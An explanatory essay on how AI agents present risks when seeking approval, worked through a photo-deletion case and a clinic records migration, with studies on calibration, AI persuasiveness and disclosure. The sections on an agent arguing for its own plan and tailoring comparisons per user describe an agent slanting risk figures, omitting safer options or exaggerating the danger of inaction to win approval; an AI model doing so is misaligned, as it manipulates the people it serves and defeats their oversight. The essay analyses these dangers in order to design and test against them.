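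An everyday comparison would give the woman no reason to delete anything. A chance of 1 in 5,000 is 200 in a million, and CMA's tables gave motor vehicles a death rate of 240 per million Americans a year, so the agent could tell her that deleting the photographs is slightly less risky than a year on American roads. The arithmetic is right, but that would compare photographs with lives and one action with a year of travel. She is the right person to ask because the photographs are hers, and her approval would not be enough if somebody else stood to lose them.

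### How models describe probabilities

Most current agents run on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model can make a fair comparison only if it describes the size of the target risk correctly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models do this. Each question gave the model 100 numbers, presented as a forecasting program's repeated estimates of the same probability. The model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven others for how certain the forecast was. The researchers set the questions in six scenarios, about floods, cancer, allergic reactions to a drug, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights, and repeated each question ten times.

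Most of the models usually gave the same answer when asked the same question again. They did worse on calibration, which measured whether a model used stronger phrases for larger numbers. The score ran from 0 to 1, and a model lost points for never using some of the phrases. On likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, the next best model scored 0.78 and the worst scored 0.18. On uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Giving the models two summary figures along with the 100 raw numbers didn't help, so they seem to have trouble turning a number into words, not doing the arithmetic.

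Six of the nine models were small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). GPT-5.4 is the most relevant model for predicting how a leading company's agent would behave, and it handled likelihood well. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues checked the models' likelihood phrases against published definitions, GPT-5.4's were off by about 8 percentage points on average, while those of most other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

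The low scores on uncertainty probably exaggerate the problem. Nearly all the numbers fell within about 14 percentage points of the middle in the least certain forecasts, and within about 3 in the most certain ones. None of these forecasts was close to "completely uncertain", so a model that kept to "somewhat certain" was not obviously wrong, but it lost points for not using the other phrases. When the researchers instead scored the answers against the spread of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, which is still much lower than its score on likelihood.

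The bigger limitation here is that the lowest probability in the test was 5%, 250 times the risk to the photographs. Verbal phrases are also too coarse for very small risks. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33%. On that scale, an agent could correctly describe both a 1 in 4 chance and a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing the photographs as "unlikely".

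Doctors and drug regulators have the same trouble with words such as "rare". Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what ten such words meant. Under European Commission guidelines, a "rare" side effect occurs in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients. Readers take the word to mean about 10% on average, and the chatbots' average was 4.2%. If the agent described its 1 in 5,000 chance as "rare", it would be following the guidelines, but the woman might well think the risk was 500 times as large as it is.

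The chatbots often gave no number, including in 31% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 94% of those from ChatGPT-4o. The odds of getting no number were about three times as high when the question concerned a severe condition, and more than four times as high when the patient sounded anxious. All four chatbots gave numbers once the researchers instructed them to.

The models that Jackson and colleagues studied in March 2025 are now old, so the exact rates probably no longer hold. But it is worth checking whether agents show the same pattern. An agent that gave a plain number for the risk to some photographs but was vague about the risk to someone's savings would be least informative about the most important decisions.

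Most research of this kind concerns words and numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), for instance, has models convert eleven phrases into numbers from 0 to 100. No published study seems to examine which reference risks a model picks when it can choose freely.

There is some reason to expect AI models to have bad habits when they compare risks. Schneider and colleagues found the phrase "struck by lightning" in 136 British newspaper articles that mentioned COVID-19 vaccines, and they suspect that the writers wanted to make the risk of side effects seem acceptable. Models learn from text like this. A researcher could test for the habit by repeatedly asking a model to compare the same risk with an everyday one, varying whether the plan was the model's own or somebody else's. If the model chose larger everyday risks for its own plans, it would be making them look safer.

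### Warnings and rules that already exist

Chatbots already come with one risk message, "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared it with a more detailed one in a study of AI and health information with 500 American adults. Of these, 116 saw only the usual message. The other 384 first read a series of cards about documented risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it.

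People who read the cards trusted AI less, averaging 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards specifically about health lowered trust further than general ones. Lower trust was probably an improvement for some readers, because among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

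The cards did seem to raise confidence among people who scored well on a two-question test of AI knowledge. Zhou and colleagues ran ten tests of whether different sorts of people responded differently, and this result is the only one that would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

Readers' comments suggest why the others gained nothing. Many wrote that they would be careful or check important information, but they rarely explained what they would check or how. The cards included no probabilities and no decision for readers to make. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody could attach reliable numbers to the risks of a general chatbot, because people can ask it anything and its answers vary.

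An agent's proposal is narrower, since it concerns one action. The agent can tell the woman what might go wrong, how likely it thinks this is and what she could do instead. That message could well help her more than the cards helped their readers, but the study doesn't show whether it would.

Developers have published rules that bear on such messages. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the version of 27 October 2025 discusses harm from mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine (OpenAI, 2025). To reduce this harm, OpenAI recommends measures including "controlling side effects" and "expressing uncertainty". It also wants models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask questions when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent has to fill in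 details for itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

Under these passages, an agent should be honest about uncertainty but doesn't have to give a probability, and none of them mentions comparisons. An agent could comply by warning the woman that some of the photographs might not be true duplicates, but she still wouldn't know whether the chance of a mistake was 1 in 5 or 1 in 5,000.

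### What a comparison could add

The case for comparisons is the same for an agent as for a doctor, including that a familiar reference risk may especially help less numerate people. The woman may also have only a few seconds to spare, because she is using an agent to save time.

Agents ask for approval often, and people who see many such requests are likely to start approving them without reading. A comparison with the agent's usual actions could show which requests deserve attention. Schneider and colleagues give an example from L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake struck in 2009. Beforehand, people heard that the chance of an earthquake was low, but not that it was roughly 100 to 1,000 times higher than normal for the region. Similarly, if an agent's ordinary deletions carry a 1 in 5 million chance of losing something, a 1 in 5,000 chance is a thousand times higher than usual, and the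 user should look at that request more carefully than at the others.

Software can also do things that a plant manager at a public meeting can't. It can convert two risks to the same time period and format without error, answer questions, and check that the user has understood by asking her which risk is larger.

An AI agent can also add up the risks of its actions. Suppose it takes 50 actions a day, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing serious harm. One such action looks negligible beside almost any everyday risk, but over a year there is a 31% chance that at least one of them causes serious harm. People who used the microCOVID calculator had to add up their own weekly risk, whereas an agent could show its user a running total and stop when the total reached a limit she had set.

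### An agent that argues for its own plan

A plant manager's audience distrusts his comparisons partly because he wants the plant to stay open. An AI agent may have a similar bias. If developers reward a model in training for finishing tasks, and it can finish only the tasks that users approve, the training may favour wording that gets approval, without anyone intending it.

AI systems can be very persuasive when someone tells them to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, over 18,978 text conversations. One group was 56 expert debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. On average, the AI moved people's opinions on British policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the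 debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence a person, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won by giving more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the experiments persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. People's sense that the persuader had "made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, so the woman's own judgement may not protect her from a slanted comparison. In the Japanese study of radiation in food, the comparison with smoking similarly made people feel better informed without making their answers much more accurate.

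These experiments differ a lot from the laptop case. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, and they didn't test risk comparisons. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time they surveyed people again five to ten months later. That decline matters little here, because a user only has to agree for a moment for a deletion to go ahead. The experiments show that a model could talk many users into approving its plans, but they don't show that an ordinary agent tries to.

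One remedy is to tell people about the bias. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a label marking the content as AI-generated. Almost everybody in both groups already knew they were talking to a machine, so they learned nothing new from the label. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who also read the bot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

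A notice that reveals an agent's instructions could help when a company has deliberately made the agent persuasive and admits it. It is less useful against a bias that arose during training, because there are no instructions to reveal. People who had read the instructions still moved half as far as the others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect might weaken as people get used to such notices, and an agent's user might see one many times a day.

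It would be safer for an ordinary program, rather than the model, to choose the comparison. The model could supply only the probability, the harm and the number of actions. The program could then look up a fixed table of reference risks and print the nearest one below the action's risk and the nearest one above. For a 20-micromort risk, a table made from the figures for anaesthetics, parachute jumps and scuba diving would give one general anaesthetic (10 micromorts) and a year's diving by an insured American diver (165 micromorts). The developer could publish the table so that anybody could check it for bias.

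A fixed sentence template can also leave out loaded words such as "only". Schneider and colleagues note that phrases like "only 20%" reveal what a speaker thinks of a number.

Limiting the length of the disclosure might help too, but not enough. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at the speed of a human writer, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it, but it was still about as persuasive as an expert debater.

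A biased model could still understate the probability. Where possible, the number should come from the agent's past results or from a separate system that gains nothing from approval. Follow-up questions are also a risk. If the woman reads the fixed sentence and asks whether she should worry, the model has to answer in its own words, which are harder to control.

### A different comparison for each user

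A manager at a public meeting has to choose one comparison for the whole room, but an AI agent could choose a different one for each person, and it may know a lot about them. Suppose it proposes something with a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing the user, or 20 micromorts. On the British figures, that is the risk of travelling 7,400 miles by car or 176 miles by motorcycle. Someone who travels 7,400 miles by car in an ordinary year may find the car comparison reassuring, while someone who hates driving may find it frightening. A keen motorcyclist may think of 176 miles as a pleasant day's ride. An agent that had read each person's messages could give each of them whichever accurate comparison was most likely to make them agree.

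Tailoring a risk comparison to the person can also be honest, because someone who has never been near a motorcycle learns little from a risk given in motorcycle miles. A doctor who knows her patient would choose a comparison that the patient understands.

The user could get most of the benefit by choosing her own reference risks from the published table when she sets up the agent. The agent has not proposed anything yet, so neither of them can know which choices would favour a particular plan. The program would then use her choices every time. She could later replace any that meant little to her, but the agent could not change them.

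Schneider and colleagues suggest that anyone who communicates a risk should ask whether the audience has agreed to be persuaded, and whether they have a duty to inform instead, as a doctor does with a patient. Someone who asks an agent to tidy her laptop has not agreed to be persuaded. Someone who tells her agent to nag her into backing up her files might be an exception, since she has chosen both the aim and the method.

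### The same bias across a million users

Suppose a surgeon uses a misleading comparison with 200 patients a year. If it persuades 5% of them to accept an operation they would otherwise have refused, and the operation kills 1 patient in 500, it will cause about one extra death every 50 years. A popular agent could do much more damage. Suppose a million people get the photograph proposal, the true chance of a wrong match is 1 in 500, and a misleading comparison persuades 5% of them to approve when they would otherwise have refused. Those 50,000 extra approvals would lead to about 100 people losing their photographs.

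A patient who doubts a surgeon's comparison can ask another surgeon, who will probably put the risk differently. But someone who doubts an AI agent's comparison may ask another agent that runs on the same model and get the same answer, which could look like independent confirmation.

A bias is easier to find and correct when it is the same everywhere. A tester can put one proposal to a model thousands of times, with different imaginary users, and record the comparisons it makes, which no hospital could do with its surgeons. If the tester finds a fault, the developer can correct it for every user at once.

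Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it saw the same numbers, which gives some reason to think such tests would work. But picking from seven phrases is easier to do consistently than writing a paragraph, and most of the other models became less consistent when the researchers raised the setting that makes answers more random. Since the chatbots in Jackson's study answered anxious patients differently, testers would also need to include worried users, rushed users and users who argue back. Testers would have far less to check if a program printed the comparison from a fixed table.

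### Actions with no record

Surgeons can estimate risk by counting past operations, but an agent may be proposing something nobody has done in quite the same way. To be 95% confident that the chance of a wrong match is below 1 in 5,000, a developer would need to see about 15,000 similar deletions without one. Even then, the woman's laptop might contain something the others didn't, such as scanned prints that differ only in the handwriting on the back.

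Without such a record, the 1 in 5,000 is the model's own judgement, and comparing it with a count of road deaths makes it look more solid than it is. The model could give a range instead of a single number. Schneider and colleagues report that most studies found no loss of trust when people saw an estimate as a numerical range, though at least one found a loss. Vague statements such as "there is some uncertainty" had worse effects. Numbers are also the better choice for an agent because models are very poor at choosing words for uncertainty.

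If the evidence put the risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, a comparison could still give the woman a rough idea of it. But if the range were 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000, no single everyday risk could represent it. Using the middle of that range would hide the possibility of serious danger, and using the top might frighten her for nothing. With a range that wide, the agent should tell her that it doesn't know the risk well enough to compare it with an everyday one.

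The woman can still make a good decision in that case if one method is safer whatever the true number is. If she has an external drive, the agent could move the 6,000 photographs there instead of deleting them. This would free just as much space, and she could copy them back if the matching turned out to be wrong. She doesn't need to know whether the original risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000 to see that this is better.

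### Closer benchmarks than everyday life

The external drive is an example of a comparison between options. Schneider and colleagues think the most useful context for people choosing between options is usually the expected result of each one. Their example is a chart that compared the chance of serious harm from the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine with the chance of going into intensive care with COVID-19. Newspapers had compared the vaccine's side effects with lightning. An agent can nearly always offer at least one comparison between options.

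The first alternative to consider is usually not acting, which is rarely free of risk. The woman's laptop may be so full that it has stopped backing itself up. If the chance that its disk fails in the next year is 1 in 50, then doing nothing is about a hundred times as likely as the deletion to lose her the photographs. She would want to know that, but an agent that favours its own plan could exaggerate the danger or treat a short delay as if it were permanent. If she waits a week while she buys a drive, the chance that the disk fails in that time is only about 1 in 2,600.

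Every disclosure should include a safer method, but the agent usually draws up the list of options and might leave it out. A developer could reduce this danger by requiring the agent to include the most reversible version of its plan, with the time and money it would take. When the reversible version takes almost no time or money, the agent should use it, because even a well-made comparison doesn't justify a risk that the agent could have removed.

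Another comparison is with a person doing the same task. Suppose the woman would otherwise sort the photographs herself and wrongly delete 1 in every 2,000, or about three of the 6,000. The agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing all 6,000, an average loss of 1.2 photographs. The agent does better on average, but its loss would come all at once. Many people would rather lose three photographs for certain than take even a tiny chance of losing their whole collection, so the disclosure has to give the size of the possible loss as well as the average.

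The human benchmark is fair only if a person would do the job. If the woman would never get round to it, the alternative is a full laptop. Her own error rate may also differ from the average, and there is probably no good record of either. A developer may like this benchmark because it is easy to beat. Being safer than a tired person doesn't make a plan acceptable if copying the files first would be safer than both. The argument that it does is a version of the acceptability claim, with human error in place of driving.

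Everyday risks are still useful if the woman has seen her options and asks whether 1 in 5,000 is a lot. Since she stands to lose photographs and not her life, a chance that involves no danger may be a better comparison. The chance of tossing twelve heads in a row is 1 in 4,096, close to the agent's figure. The agent could also ask her to picture a town of 5,000 households that all approve the same deletion, where one household loses its photographs. Neither comparison implies that she ought to accept the risk because she already drives a car. It is unclear whether either would give her a better feeling for the number than the road deaths would.

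## Writing the comparison for one proposed action

The woman with the laptop was deciding about her own photographs. An agent's message is harder to write when the person approving the action is not the one it could harm, as in the following case. The clinic and the agent are invented, as are all figures without a named source.

A small clinic keeps its patient records on an ageing computer system. An AI agent offers to move them to a new system overnight, using a tool that has permanently lost data in 3 of 6,000 earlier moves. The clinic's manager has to decide whether to allow the move.

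### The harm, the estimate and the exposure

If the move fails, the clinic permanently loses its records, including patients' allergies, prescriptions and test results. The manager consents to the risk, but the patients would bear most of the harm, since a doctor might prescribe a drug that one of them is allergic to. The risks the manager accepts in her own life therefore have little bearing on whether she should approve this one.

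The message should give the chance of losing the records, because the tool's history measures that chance. Nobody has counted how often such a loss injures a patient, so the agent cannot honestly convert the risk into micromorts.

Three losses in 6,000 moves is a rate of 1 in 2,000, but three losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% range runs from about 1 in 9,700 to 1 in 680. If the true rate were 1 in 9,700, there would be only a 2.5% chance of three or more losses in 6,000 moves, and if it were 1 in 680, there would be the same chance of three or fewer. The range accounts only for chance, so the risk could be higher still if the clinic's old system stores records in a format that the tool has rarely handled.

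The exposure is one move, because the clinic will do this only once.

### The reference risks

The most useful comparison is between the risks of the move and those of the manager's other options. Covello and colleagues also rank this kind of comparison highly, placing comparisons between doing something and not doing it near the top.

One option is to make a backup tonight, check it, and move the records tomorrow night. Suppose 20 of 400 checked backups, or 1 in 20, failed when technicians tried to restore them. The clinic would lose its records for good only if the move and the backup both failed. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of that is 1/2,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 40,000. A damaged database could cause both failures, which would make the true risk higher.

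The other option is to stay on the old system. Suppose that similar clinics have had 8 permanent losses in 4,000 years of use, or 1 in 500 a year. Unlike the risk of the move, this risk grows with time, so the message has to give the period it covers. Three months on the old system would carry the same risk as moving tonight. If a technician could move the records safely in a month, waiting until then would carry a risk of only 1 in 6,000.

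The table below shows how many clinics would lose their records if 40,000 of them chose each option.

| Option | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Move tonight | 20 | 4 to 60 |
| Back up, then move tomorrow night | 1 | 0.2 to 3 |
| Stay on the old system for another year | 80 | 35 to 160 |

The ranges for moving tonight and staying another year overlap, so the manager can't be sure which is safer. The backup is a much clearer choice. Its range reflects only the uncertainty about the tool's failure rate, and a backup that works 19 times in 20 cuts the risk to a twentieth whatever that rate is. The manager can rely on that ratio more than on the estimated risk with or without the backup.

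### Three versions of the message

The simplest version gives only the number:

> Moving the patient records tonight has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing them for good. Approve the move?

This is honest and much better than calling the risk "rare". *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, covers a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients estimated the risk of a side effect at 18.0% on average when it was described only as "rare", compared with 2.1% when they had the number. Even 2.1% is about twenty times the highest risk that European guidelines call rare, so the number didn't give them an accurate sense of the risk either.

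Restating the risk as a 99.95% chance of success would probably be worse. Freeman and colleagues found that people shown the chance of surviving COVID-19 seemed less worried about everyday activities than people shown the chance of dying, and were less often right about the numbers.

The bare number also leaves out the patients, the uncertainty and the backup. A manager who reads it can only guess whether 1 in 2,000 is high, and she may not think to ask for a safer method.

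The next version adds an everyday risk. It assumes that 1 driver in 50 has a road accident each year:

> Moving the patient records tonight has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing them for good. You are 40 times as likely to have a road accident this year. Do you approve the move?

The arithmetic is correct, but "road accident" covers everything from a scraped bumper to a fatal crash. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's figure of 240 road deaths per million Americans a year works out to a risk of about 1 in 4,200, so the agent could say just as accurately that the move is twice as likely to lose the records as the manager is to die on the road this year. The statement also compares a year's risk to the manager with one night's risk to her patients. It invites the acceptability claim and leaves out the backup.

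Some people may not understand the comparison. Richter, Giroldi and colleagues (2025), in *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, held focus groups in the Netherlands with eleven experts, eight family doctors and six patients who had trouble with health information. The doctors thought it helpful to compare a treatment's risk with that of a car accident, but the patients found it confusing. Six patients is a very small sample, but designers of patient decision aids also seem to avoid such comparisons. None of the 198 aids examined in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* used one.

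The last version puts the manager's options side by side:

> Moving the patient records tonight could lose them for good. Staff would then have no record of patients' allergies, prescriptions and test results.
>
> If 40,000 clinics chose each option, about this many would lose their records:
>
> - Move tonight: 20. (The tool lost data in 3 of 6,000 moves, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 60.)
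> - Make and check a backup, then move tomorrow night: 1. (This is a calculation from the same 3 losses and from 20 failures in 400 test restorations.)
> - Stay on the old system for another year: 80. (Similar clinics had 8 losses in 4,000 years of use.)
>
> Which do you choose?

All three figures have the same denominator, and the one that depends on time includes its time frame. Of the 198 decision aids, 123 mostly used one denominator, but only 68 gave a time frame.

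The agent could have written that the backup makes the move "20 times safer", but a relative figure can make a small change sound important, and the manager can work out the ratio from 20 and 1.

The message also gives her something to do about the risk. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on osteoporosis, makes the same point about a patient with a 20% risk of fracture in the next five years. Hearing only that number may just make her anxious. Her doctor can give her a reason to act, and a way to do it, by adding that treatment could cut the risk to 10%.

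This version still has two faults. It is long, and a manager who approves many requests may not read it. Richter and colleagues' participants preferred information in layers, with more detail for those who want it, so the agent could show the options first and the sources on request. The version also leaves out the new system's own risk. If that were 1 in 5,000 a year, it would add 8 losses per 40,000 clinics to each of the two options that involve moving. The first-year totals would then be about 28 for moving tonight, 9 for moving after a backup and 80 for staying. The order stays the same, but moving after a backup now looks about three times safer than moving tonight, rather than twenty times.

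### Sandman's checklist

Peter Sandman, who helped write the manual for plant managers, later reduced his advice on comparisons to a page. *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (Sandman, 1993) lists nine questions for a speaker to ask before using a comparison. The second refers to outrage, his word for what upsets people about a risk apart from its size, such as having no control over it or not trusting whoever is in charge. The table applies a shortened form of each question to the three messages.

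| Sandman's question | Number alone | Road accident | Options side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you sure of the data on both risks? | There is only one risk, and its range is missing | No, "road accident" is too vague | Mostly, though one figure is a calculation |
| Does the reference risk cause less outrage? | There is none | Yes, driving is familiar and voluntary | Perhaps slightly, since everyone is used to the old system |
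| Are you trying to make the size clear, and do you include smaller risks? | Yes, but without any reference risk | No, the only reference risk is larger | Yes, one is smaller and one larger |
| Would you find it useful or irritating yourself? | Not very useful | Irritating, for a patient | Useful |
| Does it seem to pre-empt the decision? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it homey, snide or slightly humorous? | No | Homey | No |
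| Is it likely to seem self-serving, and have you admitted your stake? | Possibly, with no stake admitted | Yes, with no stake admitted | Possibly, with no stake admitted |
| How sensitive is the situation? | Medical records call for care | It shows little care | It names the harm to patients |
| Do you expect the audience to resent it? | No | Yes, if patients saw it | Probably not |

None of the three messages discloses the speaker's stake. If the agent's maker charges the clinic for each completed job, each message should say so, especially since training may already have biased the agent towards winning approval.

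The question about being on the receiving end is harder to answer than it looks, because the manager reads the message but the patients bear the risk. She could ask whether she would pin the message up in the waiting room after the records had gone. She might be able to defend a choice between three options to her patients, but she could hardly defend a remark about her driving.

A message that gives only the number does well on most of Sandman's nine questions because it contains no comparison to object to. The questions help a speaker avoid offending people, but a speaker could answer all nine well and still write a message that nobody understands.

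His later advice does more to help people understand a risk. *How to Do Risk Comparisons* (Sandman, 2004), a handout on crisis communication, recommends placing a risk between a larger one and a smaller one, as the side-by-side message does. It also suggests comparing risks in more than one respect. For example, the agent could add that staying on the old system is the riskiest choice over a year but needs no work tonight.

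### Testing the message

Weinstein and Sandman proposed their seven criteria for messages that explain the size of a risk. They ask whether people:

1. understand the message;
2. agree with its advice or interpretation;
3. react more strongly to a higher dose of the same hazard;
4. react more strongly to a more dangerous hazard than to a less dangerous one;
5. react alike when they face the same risk;
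6. find the message helpful, accurate and clear;
7. make the less harmful kind of mistake when they do go wrong.

The first, third and fifth are the most useful here. A developer could recruit managers of small clinics, ask them all to imagine the same clinic, and randomly give them different versions of the message.

To check that the manager understands, the developer could ask her which option is most likely to lose the records and what period the old system's figure covers. He could also borrow the teach-back method from medicine, in which patients explain what they have heard in their own words. An expert in one of Richter and colleagues' groups advised against asking people to summarise everything. A question about one thing works better, such as how the manager would explain the backup to her head nurse.

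One test of whether managers respond more strongly to a higher risk would be to tell some that 2 in 40,000 clinics lose their records by moving tonight, others that 20 in 40,000 do, and others that 200 in 40,000 do. The share who choose to move tonight should fall as the number rises, but it may well not fall if managers see only the number. In the radiation experiment described in *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation*, homeowners who saw only numbers felt more threatened by a risk of 400 in 1,000 than by one of 40 in 1,000, but about as threatened by 1 in a million as by 1 in 100,000. The clinic's risk lies between these two pairs, so the test should use numbers close to the real ones.

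The third test is whether managers who read the same message respond alike. If half of them think the move is trivial and half think it is reckless, the message has failed, even if the average looks sensible. In their COVID-19 study, Freeman and colleagues found that people's ratings varied about as widely with each of the five page designs. For two risk levels, they also found no difference in spread from a bare percentage, so adding reference risks had not made people's reactions any more alike.

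Managers' opinions of the message are a poor substitute for these tests. The homeowners in the radiation experiment rated the clarity of the information from 1 to 4. The chart scored 3.46, the bare number 3.23 and the comparison with background radiation 3.10, yet the comparison had worked about as well as the chart.

The developer also has to decide which mistakes are worse. A frightening message may lead some managers to make an unnecessary backup, which loses them one night, but it may lead others to stay on the old system for another year, which is the riskiest of the three options. The developer should therefore count how many people choose each option, not only how many refuse to move tonight.

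It is also useful to measure whether people feel they have enough information to decide, as the New York radon study did. According to *Communicating radon risk effectively*, an interim report on that study, a one-page fact sheet did worse than hoped on the study's tests, so a short approval message may also fall short. Freeman and colleagues add that people react to imaginary results without the emotion of real ones, so a developer should keep testing the message once real managers are using it.

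### Swapping the reference risk

A message can pass all these tests and still push people towards one answer. The developer can check for this by changing the reference risk and seeing whether the decision changes. One group of managers would read that they are 40 times as likely to have a road accident this year as the move is to lose the records. Another would read that the move is twice as likely to lose the records as they are to die on the road. The messages would otherwise be identical, and both would give the 1 in 2,000 figure.

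Neither sentence describes the records or the options, so managers have no good reason to decide differently. If 70% of the first group approved the move and only 50% of the second did, the choice of reference risk would have determined the decision of about one manager in five. With 93 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Having the same chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 390 people in each group.

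Wording can have a larger effect than this. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study that gave people with high blood pressure the same facts about a drug in four ways. Few refused the drug when they read the relative reduction in risk, but 56% refused it when they read a personal probability of benefit. A developer could test the format of a number the same way as the reference risk.

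The swap test detects steering only when the things swapped have no bearing on the choice, so its result can mislead when the reference risk is one of the manager's own options. If the developer deleted the line about the backup, many more managers would probably approve the move tonight. But the line tells them about a safer method, which is a good reason to change their minds, so the increase would not show that the line was steering them.

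The developer could also test the side-by-side message with each road comparison added in turn. If managers' decisions depended on which comparison they saw, he should leave both out. Otherwise, he should keep one only if it improved their answers to the comprehension questions.

### When to give no comparison

The agent should not ask the manager to approve the move if it could make a checked backup in a few minutes at no cost. If the clinic's rules forbade moving records without a backup, she would have no right to approve the move tonight, and a comparison could only tempt her to approve it anyway.

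In other cases the agent should ask but leave the comparison out, such as when the range is too wide for one reference risk to represent. A risk of 1 in 5 doesn't need a comparison either, because the manager can already see that it is large. The agent should also drop a comparison if the only reference risk with reliable figures favours its own plan.

Past failures also affect how a comparison is received. Suppose the same company's tool had erased the clinic's appointment book last year. Any comparison that made the new risk look small would sound like an excuse, even if it were accurate. The manager would want to know what the company had changed since then.

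Finally, there may be no time to write a comparison. If the old system's disk began to fail at nine in the evening, the yearly figure of 1 in 500 would no longer apply. The agent should then tell the manager that the disk is failing and ask her to approve an immediate copy.
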